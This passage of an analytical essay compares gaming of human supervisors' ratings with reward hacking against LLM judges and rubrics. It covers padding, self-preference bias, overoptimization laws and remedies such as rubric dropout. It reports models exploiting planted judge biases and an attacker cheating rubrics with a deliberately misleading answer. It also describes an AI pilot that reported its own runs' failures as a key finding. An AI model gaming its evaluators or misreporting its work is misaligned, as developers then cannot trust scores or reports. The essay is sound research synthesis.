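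The clean score came from another language model, so it only approximates true quality. Two of the researchers scored a sample of answers by hand, and their scores differed from the model's by an average of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A greater limitation is that each judge had a single, artificial bias, which added the same bonus to the score whenever the habit appeared. A real judge's preferences may be weaker, depend on the subject, and be hard to separate from a reasonable liking for thorough or polite answers. A developer therefore can't use the dates to predict when exploitation of an ordinary judge will begin.

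That developer also has no clean score to compare with the judge's. Wang and colleagues built a system that searches training records for signs of exploitation, using only the questions, answers, rubrics and biased scores. Its best version found the exploitation in all six cases and estimated when it began to within 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which read a few answers from each of 16 points in training, missed three of the six.

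## How far the parallel between supervisors and model judges holds

A model that pads its answers to suit a judge looks a lot like an official who makes her evaluator's tea. The resemblance suggests an argument that covers both cases:

1. A pay scheme and a training procedure both reward a stand-in for some wider aim.
2. A judge, whether a supervisor or a language model, covers more of that aim than a fixed rule does.
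3. The judge makes systematic mistakes.
4. Strong pressure to score well finds those mistakes.

Therefore, bringing in a judge reduces the old gaming and invites new gaming.

The conclusion leaves open which effect is larger, so even if all four premises are true, a judge could be a great improvement or make things worse. The analogy also matters less than it may seem, because researchers can test most of the premises directly on language models. What happened in Pakistani schools is a reason to look for a problem in a training run, but the results of that search are stronger evidence than the resemblance between the two cases.

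### Testing the premises

Both settings reward a stand-in for the real goal, such as test scores for education or a suite of tests for working software. But people respond to the stand-in less completely than models do. In Andrabi and Brown's trial, teachers paid for test scores still spent less than 4% of class time on test preparation, presumably because they had other reasons to teach well. Training supplies no such reasons, but the model starts with established habits, and developers often penalize it for drifting too far from them.

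A judge usually covers something that a fixed rule misses, but it may also miss things the rule would catch. A head teacher can see whether pupils are curious, but she can't measure their progress in arithmetic as precisely as a test can. A language model that reads a program may notice clumsy code and overlook a bug that running the program would expose. The premise is therefore safer for a judge that works alongside a fixed rule than for one that replaces it. It also depends on the criteria the judge is given. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things, so even a judge that applied them accurately let padding through.

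There is plenty of evidence that both supervisors and language-model judges make systematic mistakes. Supervisors inflate and compress ratings. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews earlier work finding that model judges respond to the order, length and sentiment of answers. But a mistake can be gamed only if the one being judged can trigger it. A model can make its answer longer, but it can't choose whether the judge reads that answer first or second. Likewise, a teacher can't do much about a manager who is lenient when rating teachers in single-income families.

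The claim about pressure has stronger support for models than for people. The undeserved share of new credit rose steeply under Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge in medicine, whereas Chinese graduates who knew who their evaluator was gained only a small advantage in ratings. But even under pressure, models don't find every mistake a judge makes. The undeserved share didn't rise under the strong judge, and models failed to exploit two of the eight biases that Wang, Hao and colleagues planted.

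The evidence that judgment reduces old gaming is stronger for human supervisors, while the evidence that it invites new gaming is stronger for model judges. Andrabi and Brown compared judgment with a formula and found less drill under judgment, with only slight signs of new gaming. Mahmoud and colleagues and Wang, Hao and colleagues found plenty of new gaming, but they compared judges with other judges, not with a fixed grader on the same task. The Qwen team's work with a monitor for shortcuts comes closer to that comparison, but the team used the same monitor to measure the improvement.

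### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't say what should happen in every situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply this idea to reward functions, the rules that assign reward to what an AI system does. They point out that law and culture add implied terms to human contracts. A builder who has agreed to finish a kitchen by Friday knows he may not block the neighbor's driveway, although the contract doesn't mention it. They propose research on AI systems that can fill such gaps as people do.

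A language-model judge could supply some of the missing terms, since it has learned from a great deal of text what people expect of each other, but only if its instructions allow it. A judge that applies a rubric to the letter, as a fixed grader does, can give full marks to a reply about chest pain that ends with three paragraphs of bad advice.

### The multitask model applied to training

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model to AI systems. The system's output has $N$ qualities, of which the evaluation scores only the first $K$. The system divides a limited amount of effort, such as computation, among the qualities, and each extra unit improves a quality by less than the one before. The developer values quality $i$ at $w_i$ and the evaluation rewards it at $r_i$. The system behaves as if it valued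 that quality at

$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluation scores it} \\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if not} \end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation drives behavior, as opposed to the developer's aims, which the system has partly absorbed.

Wang and Huang's main proposition is that the system puts less effort into every unscored quality than it would under the ideal allocation, so the output is worth less to the developer than it could be. The proof assumes that output has several qualities, that the evaluation misses at least one, that the system responds to evaluation and that effort is limited. They think no alignment researcher should deny these assumptions. The proof also assumes that the formula above describes the system's behavior and that each quality is worth at least some effort. If the ideal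 allocation already ignored the unscored qualities, the developer might lose nothing.

The proposition compares the outcome with an ideal rather than one evaluation with another, so it can't show whether adding a judge helps. Suppose a reply to a patient has three qualities (safe advice, plain language and accurate detail), each worth 1 to the developer. Each quality equals the square root of the effort put into it, the system has 36 units of effort, and $\lambda$ is one half. A fixed grader scores only the advice, while a judge scores both advice and language. The grader and an unbiased judge reward each quality they score at 1. A biased judge rewards advice at 1 but plain language at 3.

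| | Effort on advice | Effort on language | Effort on detail | Value to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10.4 |
| Fixed grader | 24 | 6 | 6 | 9.8 |
| Fair judge | 16 | 16 | 4 | 10.0 |
| Biased judge | 6.9 | 27.4 | 1.7 | 9.2 |

The proposition is true of the fixed grader and both judges. The fair judge is better than the fixed grader, and the biased judge is worse than either. Both judges also draw effort away from accurate detail, which neither scores.

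In this model, a system that received no rewards would reach the ideal, because it would weigh the qualities exactly as the developer does, and rewards could only distort that weighting. This is strange for a theory of training, since developers use rewards to teach a system things it would not otherwise do.

Wang and Huang assume that every quality in their model has some value to the developer. The model includes nothing like drilling pupils in the quirks of a test, so their result is closer to a teacher's neglect of essays than to gaming. They give longwinded answers as an example, but padding that makes an answer worse doesn't fit their assumption.

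They extend the argument to systems that use tools, such as a search engine or a calendar. Each tool adds a quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 qualities and 20 tools give at least 210. As tools are added, the share of qualities that the evaluation covers therefore shrinks toward zero unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools.

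Instead of checking each pair separately, a judge can score the finished work as a whole. That score can respond to many qualities, though it doesn't reveal which of them raised it. Wang and Huang argue that one overall score gives the system only one dimension of feedback, but this seems too strong. A rubric also produces a single number, which rises when any of its criteria is met, and the system in their own proposition maximizes a single total too.

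Wang and Huang leave experiments to future work. Other recent work also uses this kind of theory. For example, Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, treat a designer as a principal who gives several copies of a model different rewards and combines their outputs.

### Matching the concepts

The table matches the problems of supervisors with those of a frozen judge, a language model that scores another model during training but is not itself updated.

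| With a supervisor | With a frozen judge | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Influence activity | Answers shaped to the judge | Close |
| Telling the boss what she already thinks | Answers that agree with the judge's own view | Close |
| Leniency | Credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet | Similar result, different cause |
| Favoritism | Preference for its own or related models' answers | Partial |
| Capture by side payment | Nothing | None |

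Workers and models that try to influence an evaluator put effort into whatever the evaluator notices, and some of that effort is useful. A model that learns to name a second warning sign because the rubric requires one is like a graduate who works hardest on the tasks her evaluator assigned. A model that praises its own answer is more like a graduate who flatters her evaluator.

Developers could borrow a remedy from the Chinese trial and hide the evaluator by drawing a different judge at random for each answer. This worked in the townships because each supervisor had his own tasks and employees had to win his favor separately. Model judges may be too alike for a random draw to help much, since an answer that fools one may usually fool the others. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a weak and a strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions.

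### Judges that prefer their own answers

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) notes that a model may prefer its own text simply because that text is better, which makes a judge's bias toward its own output hard to measure. To address this, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had different judges rank the same answers. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions from practicing American doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written them.

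All eight models tended to rank their own answers higher than the other seven judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Part of this gap arises because each of the other judges also moves its own answer up, which pushes the rest down a little. Allowing for that leaves a bias of about 1.07 places.

The results for four of the models show why a judge's record of voting for itself can mislead.

| Model | Share of rivals it ranked below itself | Average rank from all eight judges | Bias toward its own answer (places) |
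|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 4.30 | 2.94 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.89 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 6.52 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.99 | 0.32 |

The Qwen models seldom ranked themselves above a rival, but they ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did. Claude Opus 5's bias looks moderate, but the other judges already gave its answers an average rank of about 2.0, so it could hardly have ranked them more than one place higher. The figures therefore don't reliably show which judge is most biased.

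The bias was about the same, at 1.26 places, when the judges ranked 100 of the questions without a rubric. Showing them who wrote each answer reduced it slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on 200 questions. A preference for certain names would have increased the bias, so the judges are probably responding to style or content. Names may matter more elsewhere, since the main finding of *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* is that labels bias judges in both directions.

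Model judges ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, but that average includes each judge's own answers, so it doesn't show that judges favor other models in their family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) avoids this overlap by having no judge score its own output. It also cites earlier evidence that judges using rubrics prefer answers from their own family.

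Ansari and colleagues had not finished their review by doctors, so their results can't show whether a model or its rivals judged its answers more accurately. The research group Epoch AI can compare models with a human standard, because it gives them tasks from its own work and grades them as it would grade its staff. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard.

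A model can miss its own faults. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment run by GPT-6 Astra. The model set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then treated those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A model judge with the same blind spot might well accept that finding.

More capable models won't necessarily be fairer judges. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study by Yang and colleagues of 20 models, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes increased it.

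A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *llm evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* suggests that a judge checks an answer by, in effect, answering the question itself and comparing the two. Two copies of one model tend to agree, so the judge is more likely to mark its own model's answer correct. On this account, self-preference looks less like favoritism and more like the behavior of Prendergast's boss, who can only reward a worker for coming close to her own estimate.

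Training compares a model's answers with each other, so if the judge adds the same bonus to all of them, the bonus cancels out, much as Ana's 25 extra points didn't change her reward for better work. But if the judge prefers the answers that are closer to its own style, that preference doesn't cancel out and will pull the model toward that style.

When different models compete, even a uniform bonus can change the winner. Ansari and colleagues cite a review which found that OpenAI's models are the most popular judges in medical benchmarking. In their own study, the two OpenAI judges showed the largest biases.

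### Why a frozen judge can't make a deal

Tirole's inspector hides faults because she gets something in return. A judge model with frozen weights gains nothing from giving a high score and retains nothing between evaluations, so the model in training has nothing to offer it. The developer therefore doesn't need to offer it larger rewards for honest reports. The model in training can still produce answers that mislead the judge, which is closer to flattery than to capture.

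This depends on the judge staying frozen. If a developer also trained the judge and rewarded it for something that rises with the other model's scores, the two could end up with high marks for poor work. That would resemble collusion even without any intent to collude. The people around a frozen judge can still be captured, since a team that earns a bonus when its model does well has a reason to choose a generous judge.

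### What is easier with models

An employer can save money by calling good work poor, so much of the economic theory of subjective evaluation is about how to make the promise of a bonus credible. A developer training a model doesn't have this incentive, because reward in training is only a number and withholding it saves nothing.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much freedom this gives a developer. In the paper's model, the developer chooses the reward first, and the language model then adjusts its outputs but stays fairly close to its original behavior. The developer cares only about how useful the answers are to the user, and rewards cost nothing, though a cap on them limits reward hacking.

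In their example, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If the developer uses those values as rewards, the neutral answer appears 23% of the time. If the developer exaggerates the rewards by setting them at 0 and 3, it appears 69% of the time. An employer who exaggerated a bonus like that would have to pay it. The developer wouldn't, but a larger reward also magnifies any mistake the judge makes about which answer is neutral.

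Friendship and the wish to avoid awkward conversations commonly distort supervisors' ratings, but not those of model judges. Model judges are also easier to experiment on. Ansari and colleagues showed the same judges the same answers with and without names, whereas a head teacher who has watched a lesson can't forget who taught it. Wang and Huang suggest that developers measure how strongly an evaluation responds to each quality, which few firms could do with a supervisor, and use the results to predict, before deployment, which qualities a model will overdo.

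### What is harder with models

A teacher in the Pakistani chain received one rating a year, whereas a single pass through the data in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs produced about 200,000 scored answers, 16 for each of about 12,500 questions. That gives training many chances to reinforce answers that benefit from a systematic error. A supervisor may eventually notice that she is hearing a lot of compliments, but a frozen judge will keep making the same error because it isn't updated during training.

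An employee also has to work out what her supervisor likes, but training requires no such step. If answers with a certain phrase happen to score higher, training makes the phrase more common, whether or not the model has any representation of the judge. Remedies that rely on a worker's conscience or fear of being caught therefore have no obvious equivalent in training.

The lack of intent can slow exploitation as well, because a habit has to appear by chance before training can reinforce it, whereas a system that could reason about its judge would not have to wait for that. Wang and Huang conjecture that beyond some level of capability, a system gains by putting effort into making its work harder to evaluate, and that a more capable system could then be worth less to its developer. Their argument is only partial and rests on the assumption that evaluation covers less as systems become more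 capable.

A judge often sees only the answer that the model submits, so it can't check claims about how carefully the work was done against other observations. Managers in the Pakistani schools observed each teacher several times a year and saw her informally in between. If a teacher boasted about her careful preparation, her manager could compare that claim with what those observations had shown.

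Showing a model judge more of the work can reduce its bias. The Qwen team's judges stopped favoring long code when they scored recordings of the web pages in use. But Ansari and colleagues found that self-preference didn't clearly change when judges saw more of a conversation. In their second test, the eight models interviewed simulated patients, and the judges ranked the interviews after two, four, six and eight turns. The bias was 0.57, 0.53, 0.62 and 0.61 places, respectively. A judge that favors a familiar style finds it as easily in a short conversation as in a long one. Extra classroom visits helped the managers in Brown's study more.

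## How strong incentives can be before judgment fails too

A head teacher's rating gives teachers less reason to drill pupils on practice papers and more reason to please the head. Neither temptation matters much when the bonus is small, but both get stronger as it grows, until a larger bonus does more harm than good. Using judgment might reduce the harm from gaming at any bonus size, or it might only allow a larger bonus before the harm outweighs the good.

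### One teacher, three kinds of effort

A made-up example shows how these two possibilities are related. A teacher can put effort into useful teaching, $x$, gaming, $g$, and influence, $u$. The formula's score is $x+g$, while the head sees $x+u$. The school gives the head's rating a weight of $w$ and the formula a weight of $1-w$, and pays $b$ for each point of the weighted score. A unit of teaching is worth 1 to the school, and gaming and influence are worth nothing.

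The three kinds of effort cost the teacher $x^2/2$, $g^2/2a$ and $u^2/2k$, so a higher $a$ makes gaming easier and a higher $k$ makes influence easier. If she doesn't mind risk, she chooses $x=b$, $g=ab(1-w)$ and $u=kbw$. The surplus, meaning the value of her teaching minus the cost of all her effort, is then

$$b-\frac{B\,b^2}{2}, \qquad B = 1 + a(1-w)^2 + kw^2$$

It peaks at $b=1/B$, where it equals $1/(2B)$. The table keeps gaming at $a=1$ and varies the rest.

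| Ease of influence | Weight on the rating | $B$ | Best pay rate | Surplus at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0 (formula alone) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| $k=1$ | 1 (judgment alone) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| $k=1$ | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| $k=3$ | 1 (judgment alone) | 4 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| $k=3$ | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| $k=3$ | 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.57 | 0.29 |

When gaming the formula and influencing the head are equally easy, giving the formula and her judgment equal weight works better than using either alone. Halving a temptation cuts the waste it causes to a quarter, so two temptations at half strength cause half as much waste as one at full strength. When the head is easier to sway than the formula is to game, her judgment alone is worse than the formula alone, but putting a small weight on her rating still helps. The best weight on her rating is $a/(a+k)$, which is a quarter when $a$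 is 1 and $k$ is 3.

In this example, $B$ determines both the loss at every pay rate and where the peak falls. Judgment that reduces the loss therefore also moves the peak later, so the school can use stronger incentives.

### When influence has an entry cost

That result depends on influence growing smoothly from zero. Often a teacher must first find out what the head likes, or spend months getting to know her. Suppose this effort lowers the teacher's payoff by 0.135, with $a=1$, $k=3$ and equal weights on formula and rating. Influence would raise her payoff by $0.375b^2$ before subtracting the 0.135, so she doesn't attempt it until $b$ reaches 0.6.

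| Pay rate $b$ | Surplus from formula alone | Surplus from equal mix |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Just below 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.375 |
| Just above 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.105 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.075 |

Judgment is now clearly better up to the threshold and clearly worse beyond it. A school that ran a trial at a pay rate of 0.5 would find judgment well ahead and see no sign of the drop at higher rates. For the same reason, Andrabi and Brown's result, which comes from one pay cycle with raises of at most 10%, doesn't show what would happen if half of a teacher's salary depended on the manager.

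The school can protect itself by giving the rating less weight. If the weight were a quarter, the teacher wouldn't start influencing the head until $b$ reached 1.2. The surplus would peak well before that, at 0.32 when $b$ is 0.64. The school gives up about 0.055 of the highest possible surplus for a wide margin of safety, which seems a good trade if it has only a rough idea of how easily the head can be swayed.

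### Rise and fall in training

In AI training, the closest counterpart to a higher pay rate is more optimization, such as training for longer or choosing the best of a larger number of answers. Both increase the optimization pressure on the judge. Doubling every reward changes little in many training procedures, because they rescale the reward differences within each batch of answers.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of this pressure on a reward model, a language model trained on pairs of answers to predict which one people would prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and trained smaller ones, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. They then optimized a language model against a small reward model. As optimization continued,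 the score the large reward model gave the language model's answers first rose and then fell.

They expressed the amount of optimization as a distance $d$, the square root of a standard measure (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) of how far the model's answers have moved from its original ones. One method, called best-of-$n$, has the model write $n$ answers and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. Under this method, the large reward model's score followed

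$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ is the initial gain per unit of distance and $\beta$ determines how quickly further optimization erodes it. This is the same quadratic shape as the teacher's surplus. Gao and colleagues proposed the equation using results for $n$ up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

For reinforcement learning, which updates the model after each batch of scored answers, they found a slower decline:

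$$R = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

Here a larger reward model changed only $\beta$. For example, if $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the score peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is 2.7. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to a $d$ of 4.5. As in the smooth version of the teacher example, a better judge makes the peak higher and moves it farther out.

Gao and colleagues also explain why ordinary noise can't account for the fall in true quality. Suppose a judge's score is true quality plus an independent error, both bell-shaped and equally variable. Then half of any apparent improvement is real, however high the score goes, so true quality never declines. A decline requires another kind of error, such as the systematic mistakes that cause distortion.

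The exact equations matter less than the general shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning equation also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, but a quadratic in $d$ fits about as well. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns against fitting one law to studies that use different tasks, evaluators and measures.

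In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalizing the model for moving too far from its original behavior had the same effect as stopping training early, and did not improve the true score at a given distance from that behavior. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar result for training on medical rubrics. A stronger penalty restored answer quality only once it had stopped the model from learning.

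### What a better judge buys

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more optimization a reward model can withstand if it learns from more data. Their theory implies that the true gain is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons the reward model learns from and $K$ is the amount of optimization, equal to $d^2$. Suppose $\log M$ is 9, which means about 8,000 comparisons. Increasing $K$ from 4 to 9 raises the gain from 2 to 3 in these units, but going on to 16 adds nothing and risks a decline. In this simplified form, doubling the maximum gain to 6 would take about four quadrillion comparisons.

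Better information therefore raises and delays the peak, but with steeply diminishing returns. In their experiments, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its judgments. The predicted square root of $\log M$ fit the peak scores far better than a straight line or an ordinary square root, though plain $\log M$ fit about as well for the smallest reward models. They also selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a model on the rewards, and they leave tests with such training and human preferences to future work.

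*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) distinguishes how deeply a model fools its judge from how soon it starts doing so. Across 12 combinations of model and judge, more accurate judges were fooled less deeply, as were larger judges within the same family. When the fooling starts may depend on the judge's own ability or on the gap in ability between judge and model. Two comparisons planned in advance went against the gap explanation, but 12 combinations were too few to settle the question.

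The models' accuracy never clearly rose in that study, so it doesn't show a rise followed by a fall. Judges accepted more answers in all 11 combinations with records, but no combination gained more than 4 percentage points in accuracy on new problems. One of the models gained about 5 points when it was rewarded for correct answers instead, so the use of a judge at least partly explains that model's smaller gain.

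With rubrics, where the peak falls again depends on the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model peaked partway through training under the weak judge but kept improving under the strong one. The biases that Wang, Hao and colleagues planted resemble the entry-cost example, because a favored habit usually spread quickly once the model had found it. A developer who stops training before the model finds the habit may wrongly conclude that the judge is safe for a longer run.

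### Keeping workers guessing

An organization can also make its criteria less predictable. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't know which part the test would cover. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when this kind of secrecy helps.

In their model, a worker has two tasks and knows which one is easier for him, but his employer doesn't. The employer wants a balance of both. If the worker knows that both tasks pay the same, he does only the easier one. The employer can instead announce that a coin toss will decide which task earns more. A worker who dislikes risk then does some of each, so that his pay depends less on the coin.

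In the simplest case, the chosen task pays $b$ per unit and the other pays nothing. If the harder task costs the worker $\lambda$ times as much per unit of effort, and $r$ is his dislike of risk, the gap between his efforts on the two tasks is

$$\frac{\ln\lambda}{r\,b}$$

as long as he does some of both. Suppose $b$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is 1.2.

| Dislike of risk $r$ | Effort on easier task | Effort on harder task |
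|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

If $r$ is 0.4 or less, the worker ignores the harder task. Stronger pay narrows the gap because it raises the stakes of the coin toss, but the employer has to compensate the worker for the risk that secrecy creates.

Ederer and colleagues show that a transparent scheme is better if the employer knows which task the worker prefers, if the worker's dislike of risk is too weak to make him do both tasks, or if the employer cares too little about balance between the tasks. Secrecy works best when the worker only slightly prefers one task, he strongly dislikes risk, and measurement noise is small or affects both tasks alike.

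They also consider an employer who chooses the weights after seeing the results. In an earlier version of the paper, this does at least as well as the coin toss, because the more a worker concentrates on one task, the less likely the employer is to pay the higher rate for it. This gives some support to letting supervisors adjust weights afterward. But both tasks in the model are useful, so the worker's "gaming" is closer to specialization. The model also assumes an employer with no favorites, and many supervisors have them.

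A random choice would not help in the teacher example, because a teacher who doesn't mind risk responds only to the average weight. Hiding the evaluator in the Chinese trial did not depend on risk aversion, because it worked by halving the return on influencing either supervisor.

### Removing criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* applies a similar idea to training. At each step, a program randomly removes a share of the criteria from each rubric, keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest. It uses the same shortened rubric for all 16 answers to a question, so their scores remain comparable.

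A model in training isn't risk-averse, so Ederer and colleagues' explanation doesn't apply. On average, randomly removing criteria only scales down an answer's advantage over the others in its batch, and the training procedure then rescales it. But removal makes some advantages less reliable than others. Suppose one answer is 4 points ahead because of a single criterion, and another is 1 point ahead on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both are 2 points ahead on average, but the first is ahead by either 4 points or nothing, while the second is usually ahead by 1 to 3. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore gets a less steady reward than a broadly better answer. The paper presents this reasoning as motivation and doesn't establish that it explains the results.

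The experiments used models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained on medical or science rubrics. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much to use, graded the models' answers to questions from a separate benchmark. The table shows this stronger judge's scores, in percent, with all criteria kept and with about half removed. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

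| Subject and model size | Peak, full rubric | Peak, half removed | Late, full rubric | Late, half removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8 billion | 31.2 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 27.9 | 28.8 | 23.2 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 19.8 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8 billion | 67.5 | 69.8 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 63.2 | 63.4 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 50.3 | 52.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

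Removing criteria hardly changed the peak scores but usually made the later decline smaller. In the largest science runs, the score peaked near step 200 with or without removal. By step 600, it had fallen to about 46% with the full rubric and 53% with half of it removed. In the smooth teacher example, by contrast, a smaller loss always comes with a later peak.

Stopping training at the right time would have helped much more than randomly removing criteria. The largest science model scored 67.5% at its peak with the full rubric, about 10 points more than the average late in training with half the criteria removed. Random removal therefore mainly protects a developer who can't afford regular checks by a trusted judge and so may train for too long.

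The researchers extended the largest runs to two full passes through the training data to test whether removing criteria only postpones the collapse, and the advantage lasted. In medicine, removing 20% to 50% of the criteria did at least as well as using the full rubric, but removing 60% lowered the late score by half a point, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes a good answer. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers in a batch did even worse.

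Rubrics also contain near-duplicates. If three criteria measure the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being removed, all three are removed together only one time in eight. Grouping similar criteria and removing them as a block raises this to one in two. In the paper's main comparison, grouping improved late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

The smaller differences deserve little weight because almost every result comes from a single run, and the one exception shows how much luck can matter. The researchers trained the medical model with four billion parameters twice with half the criteria removed individually. Its late score was 26.2 in one run, three points above the full rubric's 23.2, but 23.1 in the other. The 2.8-point advantage of removing blocks also comes from this model, and it becomes a 1.1-point disadvantage if the two earlier runs are compared instead of the two later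 ones. The largest science model's seven-point gain is harder to dismiss as luck, but it is also a single comparison.

### Repairing and updating the rubric

Random removal does not fill gaps in a rubric. Researchers have also tried changing how criteria combine, repairing them before training, and updating them as the model learns.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the trouble to adding up points, which lets a model make up for a serious failure with easy extras. Under the earlier rubric for a patient with chest pain, a reply that fails to advise urgent care but satisfies everything else still earns 7 of 12 points. If the rubric groups urgent care, the warning signs and not driving to the hospital into one all-or-nothing item worth 10 points, the same reply earns only 2.

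The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, then scored it on detailed rubrics and on separate criteria that physicians wrote to judge whether the answer suits the patient.

| | Detailed rubrics | Physicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| After training with added points | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| After training with grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

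In the grouped version, each group also has a clause that withholds the group's points for a serious failure, such as delaying urgent care. This version recovered some of the loss, but the answers still scored much worse on the physicians' criteria than before training. Length alone doesn't explain the decline, since shortening the answers by 42% left that score about the same.

A developer can check for this weakness before training by editing answers and seeing how the reward changes. In 300 clinical cases, mentioning an extra item without analyzing it raised the added-points reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. With grouped criteria, the same edits raised and lowered the reward by 2.2 points each.

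When trusted judges disagree, it is harder to tell when a model has passed its peak. Two judges from different companies, neither of which saw a rubric, compared answers from before and after training. In medicine, both preferred the answers from before training. In science, one judge preferred them 1% of the time and the other 90%. In writing, both overwhelmingly preferred the answers from after training.

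A tougher test is to let a capable model read the rubric and try to cheat it, since such a model can find weaknesses without a long search. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this in *ImpossibleRubrics* with 150 questions that couldn't be answered from the evidence provided. One question required an exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19. The rubric, written by another language model, gave full credit on one criterion for answering 0.0%, on the grounds that no trials existed. The attacking model gave that answer and scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

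The attacker succeeded on 8% to 26% of the questions, depending on which model wrote the rubrics, and adding safety guidance to the rubric-writing instructions didn't close the gap. The success rate also depends heavily on how the checker is set up. When Qin and colleagues changed only that setup, keeping the same 45 rubrics, attacks and scores, the rate was 33%, 76% or 67%.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar attack to write rubrics. One model looks for a bad answer that gets full marks, and another revises the rubric to catch it, for up to seven rounds. For example, a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France may gain a criterion that catches the claim that Paris is in Asia. The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77% of the time, compared with 70% for rubrics written in one step. Training with them also produced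 the best model in 13 of 15 tests. These results don't show how the rubrics would hold up in much longer training, when a model may find weaknesses that the attacker missed.

Updating a rubric during training can deal with weaknesses as they appear. In one writing run, the *EvoRS* (2026) system detected that answers full of word-count tags and leftover template text were getting high rewards, and it added a penalty at step 15. *MetaRubric* (2026) also uses a model's errors to revise and reweight the rubric's criteria.

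*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) alternates between training the model and improving the rubrics. It switches to the rubrics when the rewards stop distinguishing between answers, and back to the model when the rubrics stop improving. It keeps the judge frozen and rewards the rubric writer for telling better answers from worse ones, so neither gains from generous marks.
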